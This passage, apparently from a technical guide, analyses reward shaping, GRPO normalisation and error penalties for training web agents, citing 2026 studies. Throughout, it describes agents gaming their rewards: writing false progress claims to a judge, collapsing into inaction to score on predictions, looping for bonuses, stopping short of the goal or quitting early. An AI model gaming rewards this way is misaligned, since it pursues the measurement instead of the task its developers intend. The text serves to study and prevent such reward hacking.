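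The proof uses the same telescoping sum, which requires the value added when the agent enters a state to equal the value subtracted when it leaves, apart from the discount. Suppose a progress model scores the full cart at 0.4 when the agent arrives, and an update then raises the score to 0.6. If the program stores the 0.4 and subtracts it on the next step, the two values cancel. If it recomputes the score with the updated model and subtracts 0.6, the agent loses 0.2 only because the model changed.

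Most training code updates its models between batches of rollouts, so each rollout is normally scored by one model version. A rollout is more likely to mix scores from different versions when a method stores old rollouts and reuses them. The program should then either keep all the original scores or recompute every score in the rollout with the same version.

Devlin and Kudenko found that the guarantee holds even when the potentials are random and never converge. However, shaping with changing potentials is no longer equivalent to setting initial values, because initial values can't reflect later changes. Their proof assumes endless rollouts, so a web agent also needs Grześ's requirement that the potential be zero at the end of each episode. Grześ notes that his analysis also applies to changing potentials.

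### Potentials that depend on history, a model or the agent's words

The sum telescopes whatever Φ measures, as long as each point in the rollout has a single value of Φ, used once on arrival and once on departure. This condition makes it easier to see which designs are safe.

A marker such as "the agent has opened the kettle's page" depends on the past and can't be read from the current page. Such a marker still works if the state includes the history, as in MiRA, which defines the state as the current page together with all previous actions. If the learner has a value function, it should receive the same history. Otherwise the same page will produce different rewards, and nothing in the function's input will explain the difference.

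A fixed learned model is another function of the state, so its errors don't affect which policy is best. Random variation in a model's scores is more troublesome. If a language model scores the same cart 0.4 on arrival and 0.5 on departure, the mismatch adds a stray −0.1 to the rollout's total reward. Such errors may average out, but they add noise to training. Storing and reusing the first score avoids them and halves the number of calls.

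Suppose a judge reads the agent's own notes and raises its progress score when the agent writes "the kettle is now in the cart". Strict shaping subtracts any such gain by the end of the rollout, so a false claim adds nothing to the total reward. If the final potential stays in the reward, the agent can write the claim on its last step and keep the gain. Rewarding each action with the judge's score, instead of the change in score, is even worse, because the agent can gain reward for the same claim on every step.

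Wang and colleagues do not claim that MiRA meets all these conditions. They write that practical methods, including their own, give up strict policy invariance to make learning easier. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guarantees that the agent will not be biased against the real goal. But auxiliary rewards can still create such a bias, as the cart bonus at the start of this section shows, and MiRA's success rate fell when its progress reward had too much weight.

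### One-time milestone bonuses

A simpler design rewards each marker only the first time it holds. The agent can't gain reward by looping, and no one has to track γ or reset anything at the end. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that such bonuses can still change which rollouts the agent prefers.

The next table compares four rewards on the kettle task with γ = 1. The one-time bonuses are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as the marker weights.

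| Rollout | 0.1 per addition to the cart | One-time bonuses | Change in Φ, final value kept | Change in Φ, final value zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the right kettle at once | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Adds and removes the right kettle 15 times | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops with the right kettle in the cart and the home address chosen | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Adds and removes the right kettle, then buys the 1.2-litre one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

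One-time bonuses are equivalent to shaping with a potential that counts the markers ever reached and keeps its final value when the rollout ends. They therefore have the weakness shown by the slow and quick rollouts above, and they also reward an agent for progress it later undoes. Subtracting the accumulated bonuses when the rollout stops would restore the guarantee.

Shaping rewards can be very useful even without a guarantee that they preserve the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write shaping code for small grid worlds, without requiring the potential-based form. In a world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the model revised its code in response to test runs. In an easier world, where the agent has to avoid lava, success fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with the model's first attempt, and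 revision raised it only to 54.4%. These results fit the earlier advice to shape only tasks where the terminal reward gives the agent too little to learn from. The agents were small networks trained with PPO, so the percentages are weak evidence about web agents.

### Potentials scored by a language model

On a live website without readable records, a language model could supply the potential Φ. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) sets out a framework in which a language model splits the task into subgoals, then scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this score times a constant, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential as a shaping reward.

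Their proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies, however wrong the scores are, holds only while the subgoal stays the same. It relies on the telescoping sum, but their formula scores both states of a step against the old subgoal, so the terms stop cancelling when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent completes "put the kettle in the cart" and its score reaches 1. The next subgoal, "choose the home address", starts from 0 in the same state. The program therefore never subtracts the 1, and the agent keeps a bonus for each subgoal it completes. The framework also lets the language model rewrite the plan during a rollout, so an agent might be able to collect a bonus twice for similar subgoals.

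Scoring the next state against the new subgoal would make the sum telescope, but completing a subgoal would then reduce the agent's reward by 1. A better potential would be the number of finished subgoals plus the score for the current one, so that it doesn't drop when the next subgoal begins.

Hounwanou and colleagues tested their result in a three-state world, where the agent earns 1 for going forward twice and loses 0.1 each time it chooses "stay", which returns it to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. The test is weak because a world with only one ending can't produce the reversal that Grześ described. They also kept the final potential instead of setting it to zero, since they report a shaped value of 0.71 (0.9 + 0.81 − 1) for the best policy when Φ is 1 everywhere.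 Setting it to zero would have given −0.1.

Different potentials can break the guarantee even in this world. If the final state has a potential of −3 and the start has 0, going forward twice returns 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53, while choosing "stay" forever returns −1, so the agent does better by never finishing. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a negative potential, but the theorem as stated covers any bounded function, and positive scores can also break the guarantee when there are two endings.

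The experiments don't show whether such scores speed up learning. Hounwanou and colleagues first tested the planner alone on 20 grid-world tasks. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals and added about five unnecessary ones per plan. They then trained agents on a key-and-door task, but turned shaping off because scoring every step on their hardware would have taken weeks. Agents given subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO agents, with three runs each and widely overlapping confidence intervals. Training was also far too short for either group to learn the task properly.

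That pilot exposed a practical fault. The completion check looked for phrases such as "pick up", while the planner wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall". No subgoal counted as complete, so every agent spent all of its training on the first one. A web team could make the same mistake if one model writes the subgoals and separate code tries to recognise them.

### What the theorem does not promise

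The theorem does not cover learning speed. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by sending the agent to unproductive states. Even a sensible potential may help only a little. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot, found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally. However, that form was less sensitive to the size of the reward terms, which makes tuning easier.

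In theory, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. According to Klassen's slides, this choice makes learning easy because the best achievable shaped return is then zero from every state and the agent no longer has to look far ahead. For the kettle task with γ = 1, that value is 1 wherever a correct purchase is still possible and 0 elsewhere. Shaping with this potential would give no reward for filling the cart and would deduct 1 when the agent ordered the wrong kettle.

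Nobody knows these values in advance for a large task, so designers estimate them. Ng and colleagues did so in a grid world where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, at a cost of 1 per step. Their potential was minus the estimated number of remaining steps:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated length of the whole route. With t = 20, the potential is −18 at the start and −14 after the first flag.

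The theorem also concerns only the optimal policy, and training usually stops well before the agent reaches it. Two agents trained on rewards with the same optimal policy can behave very differently after the same number of rollouts. One may have learned to fill carts reliably, while the other completes an occasional purchase. Shaping that satisfies every condition of the theorem can therefore still produce a worse agent by the time the computing budget runs out, and only a comparison on the success check will show this.

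The effect of shaping also depends on how the learner uses the reward. With γ = 1 and starting and final potentials of 0, the shaped total for a kettle rollout equals the terminal reward. A method that credits individual steps can still learn from the 0.4 the agent receives when it fills the cart. Group-relative training that compares only the totals is unaffected by the shaping, so a group in which every rollout fails still gives it no signal. To get a signal from such a group, the team has to credit individual steps or keep the final potential instead of setting it to 0. If it keeps the potential, normalisation within the group determines how much weight the shaping gets.

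## How group-relative training magnifies a small shaping term

Suppose the team keeps the final potential, so that each kettle rollout earns 1 for success plus α times its final Φ. With α = 0.25, having the right kettle in the cart and the right address adds only 0.175 to the reward. Group-relative training can still give that small amount nearly as much influence as a correct purchase, and lowering α often doesn't reduce that influence.

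### One group of failures

The agent fails the kettle task in all 8 rollouts. Three never find the right kettle and end at Φ = 0. Three add it to the cart but get no further, and end at 0.4. The other two also choose the home address and end at 0.7. The table applies the GRPO formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

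| Final Φ | Rollouts | Reward at α = 0.25 | Advantage | Reward at α = 0.025 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.17 | 0 | −1.17 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.1 | +0.27 | 0.01 | +0.27 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.175 | +1.35 | 0.0175 | +1.35 |

At the larger weight, the rewards have a mean of 0.081 and a standard deviation of 0.069. At the smaller weight, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation are all a tenth as large, so the advantages are the same. When 2 of 8 rollouts succeed under a terminal reward, each success has an advantage of +1.73. A near miss that earned 0.0175 therefore gets an update almost as strong as a correct purchase does under a terminal reward.

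The ranking in this group is sensible, but the same arithmetic also magnifies meaningless differences. Suppose a model judge scores progress and all 8 rollouts end with identical carts. If the judge happens to give four of them 0.40 and the other four 0.41, the advantages are −1 and +1, and training reinforces whatever the rollouts scored 0.41 did.

### Why the weight cancels

When every rollout fails, each reward is αΦ. The mean reward is then α times the mean of Φ, and the standard deviation is α times the standard deviation of Φ:

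advantage = (αΦ − α × mean Φ) / (α × standard deviation of Φ) = (Φ − mean Φ) / standard deviation of Φ

Training code usually adds a small constant to the denominator. If that constant is 0.000001, α has to fall to about 0.000004 before the advantages in this group drop by half.

The weight matters again once the group contains a success. Suppose one of the two best rollouts goes on to buy the kettle. At α = 0.25, its advantage is +2.62 and the failures' advantages range from −0.55 to −0.10. At α = 0.025, its advantage is +2.65 and the failures' advantages range only from −0.40 to −0.35. The smaller weight nearly removes the differences between failures, as a designer would expect.

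Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, split the variance of the reward within a group (the square of its standard deviation) into three terms. With S for the success check, the split is

Var(R) = Var(S) + α²Var(Φ) + 2α Cov(S, Φ)

The covariance Cov(S, Φ) is positive when successful rollouts tend to have a higher Φ than failed ones. The table gives the terms for the two groups above.

| Group | Outcome | Shaping | Covariance | Total |
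|---|---|---|---|---|
| No success, α = 0.25 | 0 | 0.0048 | 0 | 0.0048 |
| No success, α = 0.025 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| One success, α = 0.25 | 0.1094 | 0.0072 | 0.0398 | 0.1564 |
| One success, α = 0.025 | 0.1094 | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.1134 |

In the first two rows, shaping supplies all the variance, and the division scales it to full size, however small it is. Li and Shi conclude that a dense signal helps only where it adds variance that the outcome lacks. A bad signal also does the most harm in those groups. The same thing can happen when every rollout succeeds. If all 8 buy the right kettle and differ only in length, a step penalty of 0.01 becomes the whole signal.

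A formula from He and colleagues shows how much groups with no successes count in training. A group's squared advantages add up to about its number of rollouts, unless its rewards are almost identical. For the 8 failures above, the sum is 8, the same as for a group of 8 that includes real purchases. If the agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, about two-thirds of its groups of 8 contain no success, so shaping alone could determine up to two-thirds of the total squared advantage across all groups.

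### A prediction reward that made agents useless

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what happens when the magnified term doesn't measure progress. The study lists 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished, and Wang registered predictions about the results before the runs ended. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the agent has 50 steps. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with groups of four rollouts.

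At every step, the agent also had to predict where it would be next, whether it would see any objects, and the state of any container. A fixed rule scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in score since the previous step. The shaping theorem doesn't cover this reward, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state. The reward still looked harmless, because it added up to at most 0.1 over a rollout, while success gave a reward of 10.

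The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 140 test tasks, with one training run per row.

| Reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | Standard | 42.9% |
| Success and prediction | Standard | 0.7% |
| Success and prediction | Standard, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Success and prediction | No division by standard deviation | 52.9% |
| Success only | No division by standard deviation | 57.9% |

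With the prediction reward and standard normalisation, the smallest model fell from 17.9% to 0% and the largest from 45.0% to 0%. The two larger models improved at first and then declined. Wang replayed a collapsed small agent and found that it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid moves. An agent that stays in one place can predict perfectly what it will see next. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room. Once every prediction is correct, the score stops changing and the prediction reward falls to zero, but by then every attempt fails and nothing in the reward favours moving elsewhere.

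Reducing the shaping term's weight made no difference. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, success ended at 1%, 0% and 1%, and the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2.

Advantages that large arise because Wang's training code compares the rewards of individual steps, pooling up to 200 of them per group. Four rollout totals can't produce them. In the kettle group, the 8 failures contain 240 steps if each runs to the limit, and all but seven of those steps earn nothing. Pooled normalisation gives an advantage of +6.2 to each step that puts the right kettle in the cart, +4.6 to each that chooses the address, and −0.17 to every other step, whatever the value of α. The calculation doesn't use the rollout's total, so limiting that total to 0.1 did not prevent this. Training that compares totals would produce less extreme advantages, though α cancels there too.

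In control runs, removing the division by the group's standard deviation prevented the collapse, but the agent did no better than one trained without either the division or the prediction reward, so predicting brought no measurable benefit. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random noise of the same variance, success during training ended at 23.4%, lower than the baseline's 49.5% but not zero. Magnified noise therefore slows learning, but the collapse also required a signal that the agent could control. GiGPO, another group-relative method that keeps the division, also collapsed, while PPO and two other methods without the division did not.

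The result closest to web work comes from *WebShop*. In a version with 1,000 products, the prediction reward cut success from 60.0% to 0.5%, and removing the division brought it back to 57.5%. In the full store, success fell from 28.5% to 0.5%. *WebShop* gives graded scores, so groups with identical task rewards are less common than under a binary check. Wang thinks the prediction term still dominated because the task scores within a group differed so little. The problem can therefore arise when task scores in a group are close, and all-fail groups are the extreme case.

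Wang also replaced the prediction reward with an extra training target, the correct predictions. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success to an average of 59.5% over three runs. With targets shuffled so that they matched the wrong situations, the model reached 81.4% and 67.9% in two runs, so the gain seems to come from the extra training itself. The approach can also fail, as two of three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with correct targets ended at zero success.

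The study has one author, uses one family of small models and trains for a quarter of the usual budget, with a single run for most variants. A penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions was also in the same pool, and Wang didn't log how much of the spread came from each term. Testing different weights can't separate the two terms, because the weight would also have no effect if the penalty dominated. The baseline runs are better evidence, because they had the same penalty and never collapsed.

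### Exact progress from a hidden answer key

Predicting the next observation has little to do with completing a task. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a potential that measures completed work. Its 1,170 training tasks all take place in a terminal rather than on websites. The agent works on files, for example to turn months of messy sales data into a clean database.

For each task, a program first builds a complete and correct set of data, which serves as a hidden answer key. It then damages a copy of the files and gives that copy to the agent. After every turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the key. The potential is a weighted sum of checkpoints, like the kettle markers, except that a checkpoint can earn partial credit and never scores higher than its weakest prerequisite. A correct summary built on a wrong table therefore earns nothing. The reward for a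 rollout is

R = S + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

A task enters the collection only if it passes a set of automatic tests. Fourteen scripted cheats, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, must all score zero. Φ must rise to 1 along a correct solution, fall when the agent destroys finished work, and equal 1 exactly when the success check would accept the files. The kettle markers fail the last of these requirements, as the earlier newsletter example showed. The scorer, the success check and the reference solutions share no code, so an error in one doesn't spread to the others.

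The researchers ran 24 groups of 8 rollouts on one kind of database task to see whether failures would differ enough to learn from. Half used an untrained model and half a trained one. All 192 rollouts earned a success reward of 0, but final Φ varied within every group. One agent built the whole database, reaching Φ = 1, but earned no success reward because it never submitted its work.

Training a 27-billion-parameter model on these tasks raised its success rate on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from 12% to 16% of attempts. With five attempts per task, it solved 5 of the 18 tasks at least once, up from 3, which matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 18 harder tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its success rate rose from 4% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5 reached 52%.

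Those gains combine the effects of new training data and a new reward. An ablation with a 9-billion-parameter model separates them by changing only the reward.

| Reward | Mean score | Attempts that succeed | Tasks solved in five attempts | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Success and change in Φ | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
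| Success and Φ itself at every step | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

This is weak evidence that shaping leads to more finished tasks. With 18 test tasks, the difference between 6% and 11% is one task. The mean score rose, but it gives credit for partly finished work, which the shaped reward encourages directly. The reduction in computation is clearer, because their training replaces dead groups with new ones and the success-only reward produces far more of them. Rewarding agents with Φ itself at every step reduced computation nearly as much, but more agents ran out of room before submitting, since they could keep collecting reward by staying in a good state. Hu and colleagues say that shaping helped more at 27 billion parameters, but their ablation table covers only the smaller model.

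Hu and colleagues also respond to Wang's result, arguing that their reward is safe because Φ measures exact progress. Another possible explanation is that they didn't divide by the standard deviation. One formula in their paper includes that division, but their description of the training recipe mentions only subtracting the group's mean. In Wang's runs, leaving out the division was enough to prevent the collapse. Because the two studies differ in the signal and apparently also in the normalisation, comparing them can't show which difference protected the agents. Without the division, the weight of 0.25, which Hu and colleagues never tuned, would also have a real effect on training.

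### Keeping or zeroing the final potential

Setting the final potential Φ to zero keeps the shaping theorem's guarantee but gives all 8 kettle failures the same total. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential, which changes the objective.

The slow way of working always stops at Φ = 0.7, while the quick way sometimes buys the right kettle and otherwise ends at Φ = 0. At α = 0.25, the slow way earns 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 every time, and the quick way earns 1.25p on average, where p is its probability of success. Although it never buys anything, the slow way therefore earns more whenever p is below 14%, a threshold that depends on α.

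| α | Slow way earns | Quick way earns | Slow way earns more if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2p | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.5p | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 1.25p | 14% |
| 0.025 | 0.0175 | 1.025p | 1.7% |

The threshold also depends on how the quick way fails. If its failures end with the right kettle in the cart (Φ = 0.4), the threshold at α = 0.25 drops to 6.5%. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, at this weight, the reward can favour a less successful policy only if the two policies' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

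Dividing by the standard deviation undoes the benefit of a very small α, the simple solution suggested by the last row of the table. Suppose α is 0.025, the quick way succeeds 5% of the time, and each group of 8 contains four rollouts of each kind. With α this small, the quick way earns more on average, 0.051 against 0.0175. But in 81% of groups all four quick attempts fail, and there the slow rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the quick ones −1. In the other groups the quick way comes out ahead, usually by much less. Averaged over all groups, the slow way's advantage is about +0.75 and the quick way's about −0.75, so training favours the agent that never buys. To reverse this, the quick way would have to succeed about 25% of the time. If training only subtracted the mean, the quick way would already be ahead at 5%, with an average advantage of +0.017.

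The potential in this example is accurate because its markers record real progress. This keeps the agent from learning something useless, such as standing still, but the agent can still learn to stop just short of the goal.

The other option is to credit each step separately and set the final potential to zero, which requires a large deduction at the end of the rollout. Scoring the group of 8 failures this way with Wang's pooled normalisation would give the last action in each of the two best rollouts an advantage of −6.9, even if that action was a harmless scroll. A learned value function works better because it can predict the deduction if its input includes the number of steps left.

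### Choosing the normalisation, signal and timing

The simplest protection is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. At α = 0.25, each of the 8 failures then has an advantage of −0.08, +0.02 or +0.09, while the purchase in the mixed group has +1.03. Failures still provide a signal, but it scales with their rewards, so reducing α reduces it.

Another method is to normalise success and shaping separately and apply the weight afterwards, so that the weight no longer cancels. Li and Shi recommend separate normalisation. In the group of failures, a weight of 0.025 would then reduce the largest advantage from 1.35 to 0.034. Normalisation would still stretch meaningless differences to the full size the weight allows. Wang tried a version with the prediction term capped at 0.1. This version prevented the collapse, but its two runs reached only 27.9% and 32.1%, compared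 with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines.

Two requirements that Li and Shi set for the signal can be measured before training. First, rollouts by the untrained agent must reach different values of Φ within a group. Second, Φ must rise as the task gets closer to success. A positive covariance between Φ and S is some evidence of this, but the kettle markers nearly guarantee it because every success ends at Φ = 1. A better test is whether the success rate increases with each level of Φ that rollouts reach, as in the earlier table of 200 attempts.

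The team can also withdraw the shaping reward during training. If training divides by the standard deviation, lowering α gradually has little effect on all-fail groups until α is almost zero. In Wang's slow schedule, the agent's success rate began to fall while α was still about 0.068, and it later reached zero. A faster schedule, which removed the shaping reward during the early improvement, ended at 40.1% success. Once an agent had collapsed, switching to the safer normalisation for 50 updates did not restore its performance. Li and Shi found withdrawal unnecessary in theorem proving, where their potential followed the outcome closely.

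For the kettle task, the team could switch the shaping off once the agent succeeds in about 10% of attempts, when it can learn from the terminal reward alone. Removing the shaping at that point would still make a difference, because at α = 0.25 the slow way earns more than a quick way that succeeds 10% of the time.

Whichever design the team picks, shaping makes the share of dead groups misleading, because it lowers that share even if the agent is learning only to fill carts. The training log should therefore record the success rate separately from the total reward, the number of groups that vary in Φ but not in S, and the three variance terms, which Wang didn't log.

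Wang's warning rule combines three signs: the model's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its rollouts last at least 95% of the step limit. The rule flagged three collapses 13 to 73 updates in advance and raised at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Less varied choices alone were a poor warning because they also occurred in improving agents. For the kettle agent, comparable signs would be failed rollouts that increasingly end at Φ = 0.7 and use all 30 steps while the success rate stays flat.

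## Penalties for error bursts, loops and wasted steps

Web agents waste many steps clicking buttons that don't exist, resubmitting forms the site has just refused, or going back and forth between two pages until they reach the step limit. In the MiRA study, agents that got stuck midway accounted for 42% to 49% of failures. Progress markers can't discourage this directly, because an agent that fails ten clicks in a row has the same Φ as one that reads ten useful pages. A penalty can distinguish the two, but it also lowers the expected reward of every attempt, so an agent that rarely succeeds may get the highest reward by not trying.

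### What a program can count

| Event | Where the program finds it | When it isn't the agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected form | The shop's log of refused changes | The form didn't show which fields it required |
| Click on a missing element | The browser's error message | The element vanished after the agent received the page |
| Error page | The status code of the shop's response | A link on the site is broken |
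| Repeated action with the same result | The agent's earlier steps | The page was still loading the first time |
| Return to an earlier page | The sequence of pages | The agent is comparing products |

The failures in the first three rows count towards an error burst, which is three or more failed or rejected actions within five steps. Repeats and returns need a definition of "the same". *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that call software tools instead of using a browser, counts a repeat only if the same call, with the same arguments, returns the same result as before. By this rule, clicking "next page" five times is not a loop if each click shows new kettles. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalizes any step whose observation has already appeared in the rollout, whatever the action. It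 reports higher success and fewer repeated or invalid actions on WebShop and on ALFWorld's household chores.

Both rules give false positives on comparison shopping. If an agent opens six kettles to read their capacities and returns to the results page after each one, Dupty and colleagues' rule penalizes all six returns. Chen and colleagues' rule flags the last five, because "go back" has already led to that results page. The program can avoid this by also comparing the page on which the agent acted. Going back from the second kettle then differs from going back from the first, while a real loop between two pages still counts from its second round.

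A penalty can also start only after a few visits. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play Pokémon Red, penalizes the agent for revisiting a map position only after three visits, and increases the penalty after five. It also searches the last 20 actions for short cycles and gives a small bonus for breaking out of one. That bonus is risky because an agent could start new cycles to break them.

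Exact matching of page text is also less reliable on the web. Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid their penalty only by reaching a different state, because it controls its actions and not the text it receives. This holds in ALFWorld, which describes each state in fixed sentences. On a website, the agent can type a stray letter into the search box and get a page whose text matches no earlier page. A clock or a rotating advertisement also changes the text, even when the agent does nothing.

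### Telling the agent's errors from the site's

Penalizing an error is useful only if the agent could have avoided it. In the test shop, the server log is usually enough to tell. The agent is at fault if the shop refuses an order because the postcode is missing, but not if the server times out. An error page counts against an agent that typed the address itself, but not against one that followed a link. A click on a missing element counts only if the element was already missing from the page the agent last received. In unclear cases, the team can restore the saved records and have a script repeat the action. If it works the second time, the agent was probably not at fault.

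The program that penalizes repeated actions should compare pages only once the browser has finished loading. Otherwise, if the agent presses "Place order" and nothing has changed two seconds later, a second press looks like a pointless repeat even though the shop may just be busy.

On live websites, the training team has no server log, and training itself can cause errors. Bai and colleagues found that sites blocked their agents more often as training went on, so they used GPT-4o to recognise blocked pages and left those sites out of later training. Their own system also caused crashes. When 256 browsers shared 64 processors, far fewer rollouts crashed once each kind of request had its own queue, so a penalty for crashes would have punished the agent for problems with the team's scheduling.

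Even a few false flags may harm training. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule for flagging violations with a model that judged its own behaviour on simulated customer-service tasks. The model caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. Agents trained with the rule averaged 0.38 violations per episode and succeeded in 33% of attempts, while those trained with the model's flags averaged 0.94 and never succeeded. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the 6% of flags that were false. However, the success rate under the rule has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points over three runs, which is what one run at 100% and two at 0% would give. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how many false flags are too many.

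### Why one error is useful and a burst is not

An agent that submits a checkout form without a postcode gets a message naming the missing field. The error uses one step and may reveal something no page displayed. Penalizing the error teaches the agent to avoid forms it is unsure about, even though it must submit one to make a purchase. Three errors within five steps, however, suggest that the agent is ignoring the messages.

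Dupty and colleagues' rule makes a similar distinction. It penalizes a failure only if the agent has already received the same error message, even if a different action caused it. On a site that words each refusal differently, the agent can fail once per message without a penalty, which seems right because each message gives it new information.

Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so a better test of whether loops cause failure is to remove them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, their training method cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7. Success barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Removing loops saves computation in either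 case, but apparently it raises success only if the model can make use of the saved steps.

Poor memory also causes loops. The smaller model looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its full history and in 57.3% when it had only a summary. Deleting the record of its latest call raised its chance of immediately repeating that call from 3.3% to 48.8%. Many web agents have this problem because, as Bai and colleagues note, they usually see only about the last three pages. An agent that can't see that it has already tried a button will learn little from a penalty for trying it again. A team should therefore fix the agent's notes or history before penalizing loops.

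### Four ways to charge for errors

The table shows the rewards that four designs give the same kettle rollouts, with a terminal reward of 1 for success and no progress reward. After penalizing a burst, the program resets its error count, so it takes three new errors to trigger the next penalty.

| Rollout | 0.05 per error | 0.05 per burst, at most 0.15 | 0.01 per step | Rollout ends at first burst |
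|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the right kettle at step 20 after two separate errors | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Makes three errors in a row, recovers and buys it at step 28 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Clicks a missing button 24 times and runs out of steps | −1.20 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Gives up on the first step | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

**A penalty for each error** makes the agent cautious, but the total has no limit, and twenty errors cancel out the reward for a correct purchase. The agent also learns to avoid the actions most likely to fail, which early in training include many that it needs to practise. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) uses a steeper penalty for repetition, 3 × (2ⁿ⁻² − 1) for a streak of n. The penalty is 3 for the third repetition, 9 for the fourth and 765 for the tenth. This should end streaks quickly, but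 a single long streak can outweigh everything else in the reward.

**A penalty per burst** doesn't punish isolated errors, and the cap limits the total to three bursts. Later errors aren't penalized, so the penalty can't help an agent that is already hopelessly stuck. The agent can also avoid the penalty by spacing out its errors. If it repeats a pattern of two errors and three scrolls, no five consecutive steps contain three errors, and it can make 12 errors in 30 steps without a burst penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.01 per step doesn't prevent this, because three scrolls lose only 0.03 while a burst loses 0.05. Excluding scrolls and waits from the five-step count prevents it.

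**A step penalty** teaches the agent to take fewer steps, but it penalizes a useful step, such as reading a kettle's capacity, as much as a failed click. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by comparing fewer products. Li and Shi found that a step penalty made training worse on a series of file-editing tasks, and they consider it useful only for very long tasks.

**Ending the rollout** after an error burst saves browser time, but the agent loses whatever chance of success it had left. An agent that would have succeeded 60% of the time loses 0.6 on average, while one with almost no chance of success loses almost nothing. The agent also never practises recovering. If there is a step penalty as well, a struggling agent has an incentive to end the rollout on purpose, because three deliberate errors incur a penalty of 0.03 and 20 more steps incur 0.20. A stricter trigger does less harm.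 According to Chen and colleagues, the OpenHands coding agent counts as stuck only when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

### When giving up pays

Suppose the kettle agent has used 10 steps and has 20 left. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the agent typically runs into two more error bursts, with a penalty of 0.05 each. If it continues, the penalties add up to 20 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. If the chance of success is p, the agent's average further reward is p − 0.30 for continuing and 0 for stopping, so it does better to stop whenever p is below 30%.

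This assumes that a successful attempt incurs the same penalties as a failed one. If success takes only 10 more steps and one burst, the penalties total 0.15 and the threshold falls to about 26%. An untrained agent has reason to quit on the first page. With a 5% chance of success, a 30-step attempt returns 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25 on average, even without any bursts, while giving up at once returns −0.01. The penalties therefore discourage attempts by the agents that most need practice.

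An agent can still learn to give up early even when penalties are small enough that every success earns more than every failure. In the kettle task, the worst success takes 30 steps and three error bursts and still earns 0.55, but an agent that expects to fail either way loses less by stopping early. Shaping with a final potential of zero doesn't help, because it changes the return from stopping and from continuing by the same amount. Group-relative training can make the problem worse, because when every rollout in a group fails and the only penalty is per step, the rollout that gives up first gets the highest advantage.

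The opposite bias exists too. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer rollouts and later endings.

Three changes make giving up less attractive in the example.

| Change | Stopping at step 10 returns | Continuing returns | Stopping is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | p − 0.30 | 30% |
| Charge for the unused steps when the agent gives up | −0.20 | p − 0.30 | 10% |
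| Divide all charges by 10 | 0 | p − 0.03 | 3% |
| Deduct the charges only from successful rollouts | 0 | 0.60p | Never |

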